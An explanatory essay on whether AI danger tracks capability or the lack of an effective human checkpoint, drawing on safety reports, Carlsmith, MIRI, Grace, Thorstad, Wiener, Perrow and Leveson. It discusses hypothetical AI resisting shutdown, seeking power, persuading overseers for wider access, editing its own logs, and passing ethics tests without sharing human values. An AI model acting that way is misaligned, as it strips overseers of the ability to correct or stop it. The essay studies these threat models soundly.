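# Whether AI danger tracks intelligence or the absence of a human checkpoint

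## The two claims and the terms they need

Researchers and officials who work on AI safety disagree about where the danger comes from. Some think it comes from the systems' abilities, because AI that is better at planning, persuading and writing software can do more damage and is harder to stop. Others think it comes from the arrangements around a system, and that serious harm happens wherever an automated process, clever or simple, can cause it and nobody can intervene. A government worried about ability will measure how capable each new model is, while one worried about missing safeguards will examine what each system can affect and who can stop it.

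A ten-line script runs every night on a company's server and deletes customer records more than seven years old. It has permission to delete anything in the database. A very capable AI model writes software and argues a case better than most specialists, but it can only display text to one reader. Ability does not settle which of the two is more dangerous. If a colleague changes the date format in the database, the script may treat every record as old and delete them all. If the backup job then copies the empty database over the last good copy, the loss is permanent. The model cannot delete any records, but it could give its reader bad advice or talk the reader into something foolish. What happens next depends on how well the reader can judge the advice and what the reader has the power to do. In both cases, the danger depends on the route from the system's output to the harm and on what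 stands along that route.

### What a system can do, may do and tends to do

In this debate, danger means the risk of serious harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines risk the same way.

*Capability* is what a system can do across tasks when it tries. People use the term instead of the vaguer "intelligence" when they need to measure something. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treat it as the upper limit of performance, under ideal conditions with good prompting and ample resources. A model that can find security flaws in unfamiliar code has that capability even if all its customers use it to draft letters. *Propensity* is what a system tends to do in a given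 situation. The same model might be able to write a convincing lie but almost never do so.

*Affordances* are the tools, connections and resources through which a system can affect the world, such as an email account or a link to a database. As Stix and colleagues point out, they determine how close a system gets to its ceiling in practice, since a model that is good at writing persuasive letters cannot run a letter campaign without a way to send them. *Permissions* are the authorisations that determine which of its affordances a system may use, and for what. A system may be able to open a social media site and read the posts but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no connection to the site. The ten-line script has a single affordance, its database connection, and a permission far wider than its job requires.

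*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. It needs very little capability. A thermostat, for example, acts without anyone's approval. Autonomy also differs from the range of things a system can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws this distinction for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In its examples, a programming agent that may search and read any file unprompted, but not change any, has a good deal of autonomy and a small range of actions. An agent that may browse the web and modify files, with a person approving each step, has little autonomy and a large range of actions.

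IMDA calls that range the "action-space" and offers "capabilities" as a synonym, although tools and permissions determine the range. This common usage causes trouble because, if every new permission counts as a new capability, capability and danger will rise together more or less by definition, and the dispute will end without anyone having learned anything.

A *causal pathway* is the chain of events from a system's action to the harm, including any safeguards that might stop it along the way. In the script's case, the changed date format leads it to select the wrong records and delete them, the backup is overwritten, and nobody can verify a customer's insurance claim. Preventing any one of these steps would protect the customer.

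### Where a checkpoint can stand, and when it works

A *human checkpoint* is a point in the sequence leading to harm where a person can examine what an automated system does and stop or reverse it. It can come before, during or after the action.

When an action needs prior approval, the system waits until a person agrees. This is what Bengio and colleagues mean by a "human in the loop", a phrase that other writers use more loosely. IMDA recommends such approval for high-stakes actions and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. Similarly, under draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, human involvement counts as meaningful only if the review happens while the decision can still change and before it is applied to a person, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Waiting for approval causes delay, and IMDA concedes that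 continuous oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale.

In supervision during an action, a person watches the system as it acts and can pause it or take over. This works for processes slow enough for the person to notice a problem, but not for a script that empties a database in four seconds.

Audit with reversal afterwards means that somebody inspects what the system did, usually from a log and often only a sample of it, and undoes the mistakes. It protects people only as far as the mistakes can be undone. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search. Officers may release a wrongly identified suspect, but the arrest has already happened. Audit can be enough where actions can be fully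 reversed. Dayos, a software company whose practice IMDA describes, lets an agent reset passwords without an engineer and has a reviewer audit a selection of the resets later. For repairs to failed connections between systems, which are only partly reversible, a qualified engineer has to sign off before the agent acts.

Placing a person at one of these points does not guarantee that the person can stop anything. An *effective check* is a checkpoint whose holder, human or machine, has the information, time, authority, competence and independence to stop the harm. The same five conditions appear together in DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist gives a fair idea of what each would take in an ordinary office:

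- **Information:** a plain-language account of the reasoning behind each decision, with a score for how confident the system is.
- **Time:** a maximum workload per shift, and no other duties alongside the reviewing.
- **Authority:** the right to halt the entire system on suspicion of a wider fault, without fear of reprisal.
- **Competence:** knowledge of the field and of the system's known failures, with periodic tests of how well staff decide without its help.
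- **Independence:** for decisions with serious effects on a person, more than one reviewer, each working separately.

In a wider sense, independence also requires that the reviewer have no incentive to favor one result. A reviewer is not independent if their manager counts approvals per hour, or if they must justify refusals in writing but not approvals.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the philosophical version of these conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Someone who can only observe lacks causal power, as does an operator whose stop button does not work, whatever authority the job description gives them. Self-control and intentions concern the state of the person, which the five conditions address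 only indirectly. For example, if the job is so dull that any normal person's attention drifts, allowing plenty of time will not make the oversight effective.

The most familiar way for a staffed checkpoint to fail is *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. The EDPS concludes that when a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. A check can also be effective without a person involved at the moment of action. Examples include a hard limit on payments and a rule, suggested by IMDA, that blocks an agent's action by default whenever the human approver can't be reached.

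A check's success is measured by its *catch rate*, the share of harmful actions that it stops before they cause harm. If a system attempts *n* harmful actions a year, the check has catch rate *c*, and each action that gets through does *h* harm on average, the expected yearly harm is *n*(1 − *c*)*h*. An invented example shows why the debate needs all three quantities. A clumsy system attempts 200 harmful deletions a year, and wary reviewers catch 95 per cent of them, so 10 get through. Its more capable successor attempts only 50, but the reviewers trust it more and catch only 60 per cent, so 20 get through. If the average harm per deletion is the same, the more capable system does twice the damage, even though its lower error rate would make it look safer.

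### Strong and weak forms of the claims

The strong capability claim is that danger rises with capability, however a model is deployed. Even the model that can only show text to one reader becomes more dangerous with every improvement, because a good enough writer will eventually get the reader to act for it. The weak capability claim is that capability limits how bad the harm can get and which checks will hold. A more capable system may find a way round a check that stops a crude one. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that far more advanced systems will persuade people to grant them wider access, or evade the access limits altogether.

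The worry behind both forms is often *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues hold that even this extreme case would take more than capability. The system would also need a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully and a deployment that gave it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the setting is and what access and permissions the system has. Their position is consistent with the weak claim but does not support the strong one.

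The strong checkpoint claim is that capability is irrelevant and only the presence of an effective check matters. This conflicts with the definition of an effective check, because whether a reviewer has enough competence or time depends on what they are checking. An engineer who can vet a ten-line script may be unable to vet ten thousand lines of a capable model's code. The engineer is then no longer an effective check, only because the system changed. Defenders of the strong claim have to explain how capability can be irrelevant when it helps determine which checks are effective.

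The weak checkpoint claim holds that most preventable harm passes through a missing or ineffective check. Its problem is different: a careless reading makes it true by definition. If "preventable" only means that some check would have stopped the harm, then the check must have been missing or ineffective. To have content, the claim must concern checks that somebody could have specified beforehand and had the resources to run. It must also allow for prevention by other means. The simplest fix for the ten-line script might be to limit its permission to records in an archive folder, with no reviewer. The EDPS similarly insists that oversight is no substitute for sound design, and that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its owner has dealt with the risks.

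The weak claims are compatible. Most preventable harm could pass through bad checks, while capability determines how severe the worst harm is and how long today's good checks keep working. People who accept both claims can still disagree about how much each factor matters, when it matters, and what to do first.

### What "tracks" can mean

Saying that danger *tracks* capability, or the absence of a checkpoint, may mean that capability, or the absence of a checkpoint, causes danger. To test this, we would change one factor, hold the others fixed, and see whether expected harm rises. We could put a more capable model behind the same screen, with the same reader and permissions, or keep the same model and remove the reader's judgement.

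The claim that danger tracks intelligence may instead mean that the two go together across the systems now in use, which can be true even if intelligence doesn't directly cause danger. Companies have a commercial reason to give their most capable systems the widest permissions. If they do, those systems will cause more harm partly because of what companies let them do. The correlation could also be negative, if companies watched their most capable systems closely and neglected simple scripts.

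In a third, practical sense, danger tracks whichever factor best guides action by someone with limited money and attention. Many safety policies rely on a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which extra safeguards become compulsory. Ability is either measured directly or estimated from training compute, the computing power spent on building a model. A threshold can be a useful guide even if capability is only one cause among several, provided it is easy to measure and singles out the right systems. Capability can also be an important cause without yet being a practical guide. Stix and colleagues accept that capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control, and say that a framework built on them would be ideal. But because researchers do not agree on which capabilities matter or at what level they become dangerous, they advise policymakers to work for now on deployment,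 affordances and permissions, which people can change today.

### Four combinations

Crossing capability with the presence of an effective check gives four kinds of case.

| | Effective check on the pathway | No effective check on the pathway |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | A script lists old records each night; a clerk who knows the rules reads the list and deletes them by hand. | The ten-line script deletes records unattended, and the backup job overwrites the last good copy. |
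| **High capability** | An AI agent proposes changes to a database; an engineer with the skill and time tests each one on a copy before it goes live. | The same agent has deletion rights on the live database all night and can edit its own logs. |

Nearly everyone would worry most about the unwatched agent and least about the clerk's list, so those cases do little to separate the two views. But a regulator who ranks systems by capability alone will rate the checked agent as more dangerous than the unattended script, and one who ranks them by their checks alone will reverse that order.

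The columns are less stable than the table suggests, because a system could move between them without any change in policy. The checked agent stays in its column only while the engineer can follow what it proposes, which might not last with a more capable successor or in a busier month. Similarly, the very capable model's checkpoint is its single reader, so the model belongs in the left-hand column only if that reader has the knowledge and time to tell when the text is wrong.

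## The theoretical case that danger grows with capability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. According to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Bostrom argued that such AI could emerge quickly, have objectives at odds with human interests, and drive humanity to extinction. Two later texts set out the steps more explicitly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), broke the argument into premises and gave each a probability. The other text, *The Problem*, is a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence.

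Four premises carry most of the weight in these texts:

1. A sufficiently capable agent can reach its goals in many settings, including ones its designers never planned for.
2. Most goals give such an agent reasons to gain resources and to avoid being stopped.
3. Checks built and run by less capable overseers weaken as the gap in ability grows.
4. People will give useful systems access to the world anyway.

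Together they imply that some capable system will eventually have the reasons, the means and the opportunity to take control away from people. How likely that is depends on how much one trusts each step. Carlsmith's version has six steps, with probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps hold. Multiplied, they give about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10 per cent a year later. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) found many gaps in the argument but still concluded that the risk is a reasonable concern.

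### From ability to power

Carlsmith's argument concerns only systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, which a thermostat does not do. *Strategic awareness* means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

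The argument that ability brings power starts from human history. People built Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider because they can plan, communicate and learn in ways other animals can't, and Carlsmith sees no reason to think the human brain is near the limit of these abilities. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run about two billion cycles in the same time. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), "More powerful minds have bigger real-world impacts."

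Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains much of this. In Grace's example, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American of this century, can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from a society that has stored up discoveries and learned to coordinate. Even with John von Neumann on the staff, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. So we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to outdo a whole society. Grace adds that power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and trust, all of which people can withhold from a machine. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction between capability and power.

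Carlsmith accepts that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, but points out that artificial agents could also form groups and use technology. Grace partly agrees, guessing that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. So the objection works well against the idea of one brilliant machine outwitting the world, but less well against a large population of capable agents with bank accounts and network connections. Even then, someone has to give the agents this access or fail to prevent them from getting it.

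It is also disputed whether capable systems will pursue goals persistently. MIRI thinks they must, because a long project in a changing world keeps running into obstacles, and only a system that anticipates them and keeps returning to its target will finish. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its tactics whenever an opponent interferes but never stops playing to win. Grace instead imagines a household robot made of a vast number of reflexes ("if body is in hallway, move North") that tidies reliably without looking for strange new ways to get a house tidy. Buyers might prefer such a robot, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But Grace concedes that the market would probably still produce more goal-directed systems than is good for society, because some of the side effects fall on people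 other than the buyer.

### Why a machine might resist being stopped

Bostrom (2012) set out a two-part theory of machine motives in *The Superintelligent Will*. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself make a system kind. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

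One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. The AI turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the people who wanted the answer. It does this because more computing power always helps a little, not out of hostility. MIRI applies the same reasoning to shutdown. A system that has been switched off can't finish its task, so staying on improves the odds for almost any task, even if the system has no survival instinct.

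The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning runs together three claims of very different strength:

- Power would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

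Only the last would support a forecast of catastrophe, and it does not follow from the others. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it. An artificial agent with several goals might likewise refuse to sacrifice all its other goals for power.

Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which rests on counting. In a simplified version, a system can either switch off or stay on and reach any one of nine outcomes. If the ten possibilities are given different values at random, switching off has the highest value one time in ten, so nine out of ten such systems do best by staying on. With 99 outcomes, the share is 99 in 100. If staying on leads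 to *k* outcomes, the share is *k*/(*k* + 1), which approaches 1 as *k* grows.

Thorstad replies that nobody assigns a system's values at random. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her, but adding crimes to the list of options does not make a decent person more likely to commit one. Whether a trained system resembles the decent person or an agent with random values depends on how training shapes it, which the theorem does not model. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, assumes random desires and still finds only limited biases in how such agents choose, including preferences for leaving less to chance and for keeping their present desires. On Thorstad's reading, even a preference for keeping options open need not favour getting rid of humans, since an agent without humans has fewer others to deal with.

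Grace objects that gaining power can take too much effort to be worthwhile. Taking over the world would, all else equal, help someone find romance, but it is so difficult and takes so many resources that nobody looking for a partner considers it. A very capable system told to increase Amazon's market share might find that selling people too much stuff works better than killing them. Many systems may also have goals that end within the week, which gives them little reason to spend years gathering power.

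The two sides differ most on how far a machine's goals will stray from the intended ones. Grace compares learning values to learning faces. Someone listing human values from memory might leave one out, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose. MIRI draws the opposite lesson from evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar and fat instead. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused with sensible reasons. This is weak evidence because it shows only what a model writes when asked, and as MIRI points out, a system can pass an ethics test without having human values.

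I would not call the premise false on this showing, but its defenders have not proved the catastrophic version.

 

Carlsmith's argument assumes less than that version. It requires only that some deployed systems seek power and that their combined efforts add up to catastrophe. Even if no catastrophe follows, the modest claim that staying switched on helps a system with most tasks is enough to give overseers reason to worry.

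### Overseers who fall behind

The premise about checks matters most for this dispute because the rival view relies on those checks. MIRI's main example is training by human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If overseers can't follow a plan that a system proposes, their approval is weak evidence that the plan is good. OpenAI conceded in 2023, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us".

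Of the five conditions for an effective check, competence is the first to weaken as the gap in ability between system and reviewer widens. Information weakens next, since an explanation is of no use to a reviewer who can't assess it, and time runs short if the system works much faster than the reviewer. The reviewer's authority can remain intact, so a check may look sound on an organisation chart long after it has stopped working.

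Good behaviour in advance testing is also limited evidence of how a system would behave if it could take over, because a system that cannot take over is in a different situation. MIRI compares such testing to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game while they know they are being observed.

But checking is often easier than doing. A short program can verify a formal proof that no human could have found, and a payment limit stops a large transfer whether or not anyone understands why it was requested. So the premise is strongest for work that people must understand to judge, such as a long-term strategy or a new scientific theory, and weakest where a simple rule can identify harmful actions.

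Grace adds that overseers will become more capable too, so an AI agent should be compared with people using the best AI tools of the day. The gap between them may stay small for large, important tasks where a person has time to stop and use the tool. If capabilities also grow gradually, people will have years of experience with weaker systems before they meet the strongest.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, doubts that chains of AI overseers can close the gap. In his analogy, a fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes them for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover may seem to go well, but the company will meet the fern's needs only as far as its leaders already care about ferns. The analogy assumes that every link can rewrite the instructions.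 A chain with fixed limits at some links might do better, though nobody has shown that such limits would hold against a system far more capable than their designers.

### Why useful systems get access

MIRI accepts that a superintelligence buried deep underground, with no network connection or human contact, could do no harm. It would also be useless, and companies build AI because they want it to affect the world. Taken literally, this concession contradicts the strong capability claim that danger rises with capability however people deploy a system. MIRI holds that nobody will choose a deployment that would make a superintelligence safe.

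Carlsmith gives reasons for and against expecting AI systems to be built to plan strategically. Translating text and classifying proteins don't seem to need it, and a specialised system may do many jobs better than a general one. But planning is useful for much valuable work, and training a planner may be the cheapest way to get that work done. Grace expects distrust to slow adoption. An employer who can't tell what a system's goals are has a reason to prefer a person with a simpler tool, at least where the system is only slightly better.

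The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks history suggests that people will let machines act without human approval, as they already have with guided missiles and trading algorithms. Nielsen's most striking example is Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. Other accounts say the version that entered service left the final decision to officers in a bunker. Either way, the planners were willing to attach enormous destructive power to a fairly simple machine. Nielsen also doubts that people could easily switch off a harmful system later, because businesses would depend on it and powerful interests would defend it.

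This premise is about access and incentives, so someone who blames missing checkpoints can accept all of it. The two sides disagree about what to do next. If permissions are a choice, a regulator can limit them one deployment at a time. But MIRI believes competition makes wide permissions nearly inevitable, in which case restricting capability may be the only lasting restriction.

### The argument from severity

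Someone could reject the whole story about power-seeking machines and still rank capability first because the worst case is so bad. Simple automated systems have caused large losses, but none has come close to ending humanity. Carlsmith explains why one might expect this. The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it has no goal of spreading and does not adapt when people contain it. A capable agent seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it. A system that seeks no additional power can do harm only with the power it already has, which gives people a chance to notice and correct the problem.

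As an invented example, suppose that faults in simple systems kill 100 people at a time, ten times a year, for an expected death toll of 1,000 a year. If advanced AI has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people, its expected toll is 800,000 a year. But if the chance is one in ten million, the toll is 800, which is lower than that of the simple systems. The ranking depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure, and careful people can disagree widely about it, as Carlsmith's and MIRI's estimates show.

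Treating severity as a matter of capability alone also has two problems. Dead Hand shows that a simple system can have a catastrophic worst case if people connect it to catastrophic weapons. And as Carlsmith notes, pathogens and computer viruses spread themselves without any intelligence, so they do not fit neatly on the passive side. Capability adds the possibility that a system will acquire power nobody gave it, which makes its worst case hard to infer from its permissions. The fact that humans have not gone extinct so far is weak evidence in any case, since no one would be left to record an extinction.

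### When the person approving is the danger

Deliberate misuse does not require a rogue system. If a capable assistant asks its user to approve every step, but the user wants to kill as many people as possible, that human checkpoint protects nobody. The user may have all the information, time, authority and competence that a good reviewer should have, and will still approve each step because it brings the harm closer.

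Nielsen makes the case using the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise. Its leaders moved from predicting an apocalypse to trying to cause one. In later raids, police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people, according to the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen cites. The cult's attacks killed dozens, and it failed to kill more largely because it lacked competence. Nielsen fears that advanced AI would make such competence far more plentiful.

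A dangerous system doesn't need to have all three of Carlsmith's properties itself, because a person can supply the planning and strategic awareness while the system supplies the skill. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own, and people did the planning. Such a combination could become dangerous sooner than an autonomous agent, since the technology needs fewer capabilities. It also has weaknesses an autonomous agent might lack. One person can direct only so many systems, and people who conspire have to buy things and talk to each other, which leaves evidence for the police to find.

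Nielsen concludes that the main issue is "the power conferred by the machines", whoever wields it, and that arguments about whether AI will escape human control miss this. Work on making AI obedient could even backfire by making AI easier to sell, which would speed up its development. Nielsen accepts that this concern about power is about scientific and technological ingenuity in general, which AI accelerates.

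Misuse shows that having a person in the loop is not enough, but it does not refute the more careful checkpoint view, which requires the check to be independent. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out require an overseer whose intentions fit the role, which rules out the attacker. The developer can still have the model refuse, suppliers can screen orders for dangerous biological material, and the police can investigate. Nielsen calls this reliance on wider institutions the best sceptical response, but objects that it works only if the institutions keep up. Refusals are also fragile, because the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whom Nielsen cites, found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Once that model is in circulation, its developer can no longer act as a check, and the remaining safeguards must be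 adequate for whatever the model can do.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre takes a position between the two camps, arguing that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at those tasks). Aguirre counts AlphaGo, small language models and auction-bidding bots among the least problematic kinds of AI. AlphaGo is superhuman but narrow, a small language model is general but neither very competent nor independent, and a bidding bot acts independently but can do little else. Systems with two of the properties carry more risk, and those with all three at a high level could replace people altogether.

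Under the proposed law, developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm even if nobody could prove carelessness. A developer could avoid strict liability, though not ordinary liability, by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that its safety and controllability were well enough assured. A self-driving car, for instance, would stay under existing road-safety rules.

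Aguirre concedes much to those who fear capability. Two of the three properties describe what a system can do, and Aguirre thinks no arrangement of overseers could control a superintelligence, so the plan also includes hard caps on computing power. But Aguirre also agrees with those who worry about missing checkpoints that a highly capable and general system can be manageable if people keep the important decisions. Aguirre wants such tools to come with guarantees that give a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields.

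Aguirre's own footnotes point to weaknesses in the scheme. In one, Aguirre writes that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. This in effect accepts the misuse argument, since that system has only one of the three properties. In another, Aguirre admits that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. The scheme would also give the lightest treatment to the ten-line script that deletes customer records, because the script is neither general nor intelligent, although it can do lasting damage to the people whose records it deletes.

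Much also depends on what "autonomy" means. Aguirre includes the ability to plan flexibly over long periods, which is itself a capability. If autonomy only means acting without approval at each step, it is a setting that a customer can change in an afternoon. A developer might therefore qualify for lighter rules by selling a capable, general system as a passive tool, but the basis for those rules would disappear once a customer connected the system to a company's email and payments and turned off the approval step.

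## The theoretical case that danger lies in unchecked paths to harm

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made an early version of this case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). He worried about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it finishes. He argued that anyone who starts such a machine should be sure it has the purpose they really want, because they will get no chance to correct it.

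### Wiener, Samuel and the bottle factory

The argument doesn't require an intelligent machine. Wiener noted that machines often outdo people at a task by working faster and more precisely, without being more intelligent, and that people may not understand what a machine did until long after it has finished. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner can go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had the right to stop the factory all along, but the information needed to make that decision came too late. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles work but no longer signal their position, so the patient can't stand up.

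Wiener still thought a machine's ability mattered. Checkers programs of the time learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he concluded that their makers no longer had fully effective control over them. He thought machines came closer to dominating people as they improved. If the rules of a war game left out what people care about, a learning machine that practised on it for "push-button war" might adopt a policy that wins on points but destroys the country it serves.

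Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the best-known of these checkers programs, replied in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from those by the programmer's rules. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with similar reassurance from IBM's experts, who tell readers that electronic brains will not take over.

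Samuel's reply answers the fear of a machine with a will of its own, but the bottle factory has no will and ruins its owner by doing exactly what the programmer asked. Samuel also conceded more than his confident tone suggests, because a harmful subsidiary step was what Wiener feared, and someone would still have to notice it in time.

Neither Samuel nor Wiener later settled the matter. Samuel called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) and judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981). He also recalled that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952, partly because Wiener expected them to remain far simpler than the brain. Wiener then thought the only danger was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Computers soon became more complex than he had expected, which helps explain his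 later alarm. Two decades without a catastrophe are weak evidence either way, because what a machine can damage depends on what people have connected it to.

### Accidents without a faulty part

Wiener's factory owner had one machine to watch. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied what happens when many parts affect one another, and developed *normal accident theory* after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The theory claims that in some systems, accidents are a normal result of the design. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains its two conditions. *Interactive complexity* is the potential for parts to interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one rapidly affects the rest.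 When a system has both, operators struggle to work out what is happening and don't have the time they would need to do so.

The ten-line script that deletes old customer records has both problems on a small scale. The script and the backup job each do what their programmers intended. The loss comes from a new date format, a deletion rule and a copying schedule that nobody had considered together. The backup also runs before anyone arrives at work. If it ran a week later, the mistake would only be a nuisance. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives a larger example, the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief collapse in share prices caused partly by interactions between trading algorithms that each worked as intended.

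Perrow concluded that people should not build systems that have both properties and could cause extremely serious accidents. Adding safety devices would not help, because each addition makes the system more complex. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. A human checkpoint also adds complexity, and the person at the checkpoint needs instruments. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) recounts that two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island gave conflicting readings, which added to the confusion. Someone reviewing an AI agent could face the same confusion if the agent's log, its explanation of its actions and a warning from a second system all conflict.

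Dulac and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis but reject the pessimism. They count redundancy among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Many of the better ways simplify the system, for example by replacing a hazardous material or cutting unnecessary links between parts. Designers also don't have to foresee every accident, since lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship. They argue that air traffic control is safe because the sky is divided into sectors and aircraft are kept far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it causes harm.

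A claim that accidents are inevitable is hard to test unless it includes a date. Williams and Yampolskiy cite researchers who object that inevitability makes no practical difference if the system will be retired before the accident would happen. They also describe *practical drift*, in which staff gradually stop following written procedures because shortcuts are more efficient. The manual may then still require a check that people stopped performing years ago. Perrow did not think that every disaster was a normal accident. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he attributed the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger explosion and Chernobyl to serious managerial failures that were not inevitable.

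The theory applies to AI of modest ability. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises a 2018 argument by Matthijs Maas that even narrow AI is prone to normal accidents, because it is complex, opaque and fast, and because its designers have competing objectives and face rivals. The remedies include making AI easier to interpret, keeping it out of important social functions, and limiting its autonomy or speed. None of these requires a less capable system. But capability still matters, since a more complex AI component with a broader role makes the whole system harder to understand. Williams and Yampolskiy thought in 2021 that AI could do harm only through power that people had put directly under its control, and expected this to change with AI of general, human-like ability.

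### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who co-wrote the critique of Perrow, has a different theory of accidents. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) introduced it, and *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) gives a recent version. Traditional safety engineering treats an accident as a chain of failures and tries to make each part more reliable or to put barriers between the links. Leveson treats safety as a control problem, in which a system is safe as long as its controls keep its behaviour within constraints such as a maximum pressure in a reactor.

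The basic unit is a feedback loop in which a controller, either a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives information about the result. The controller chooses its commands using a *process model*, its picture of the process's current state. If that picture is wrong, a controller in perfect working order can issue a disastrous command.

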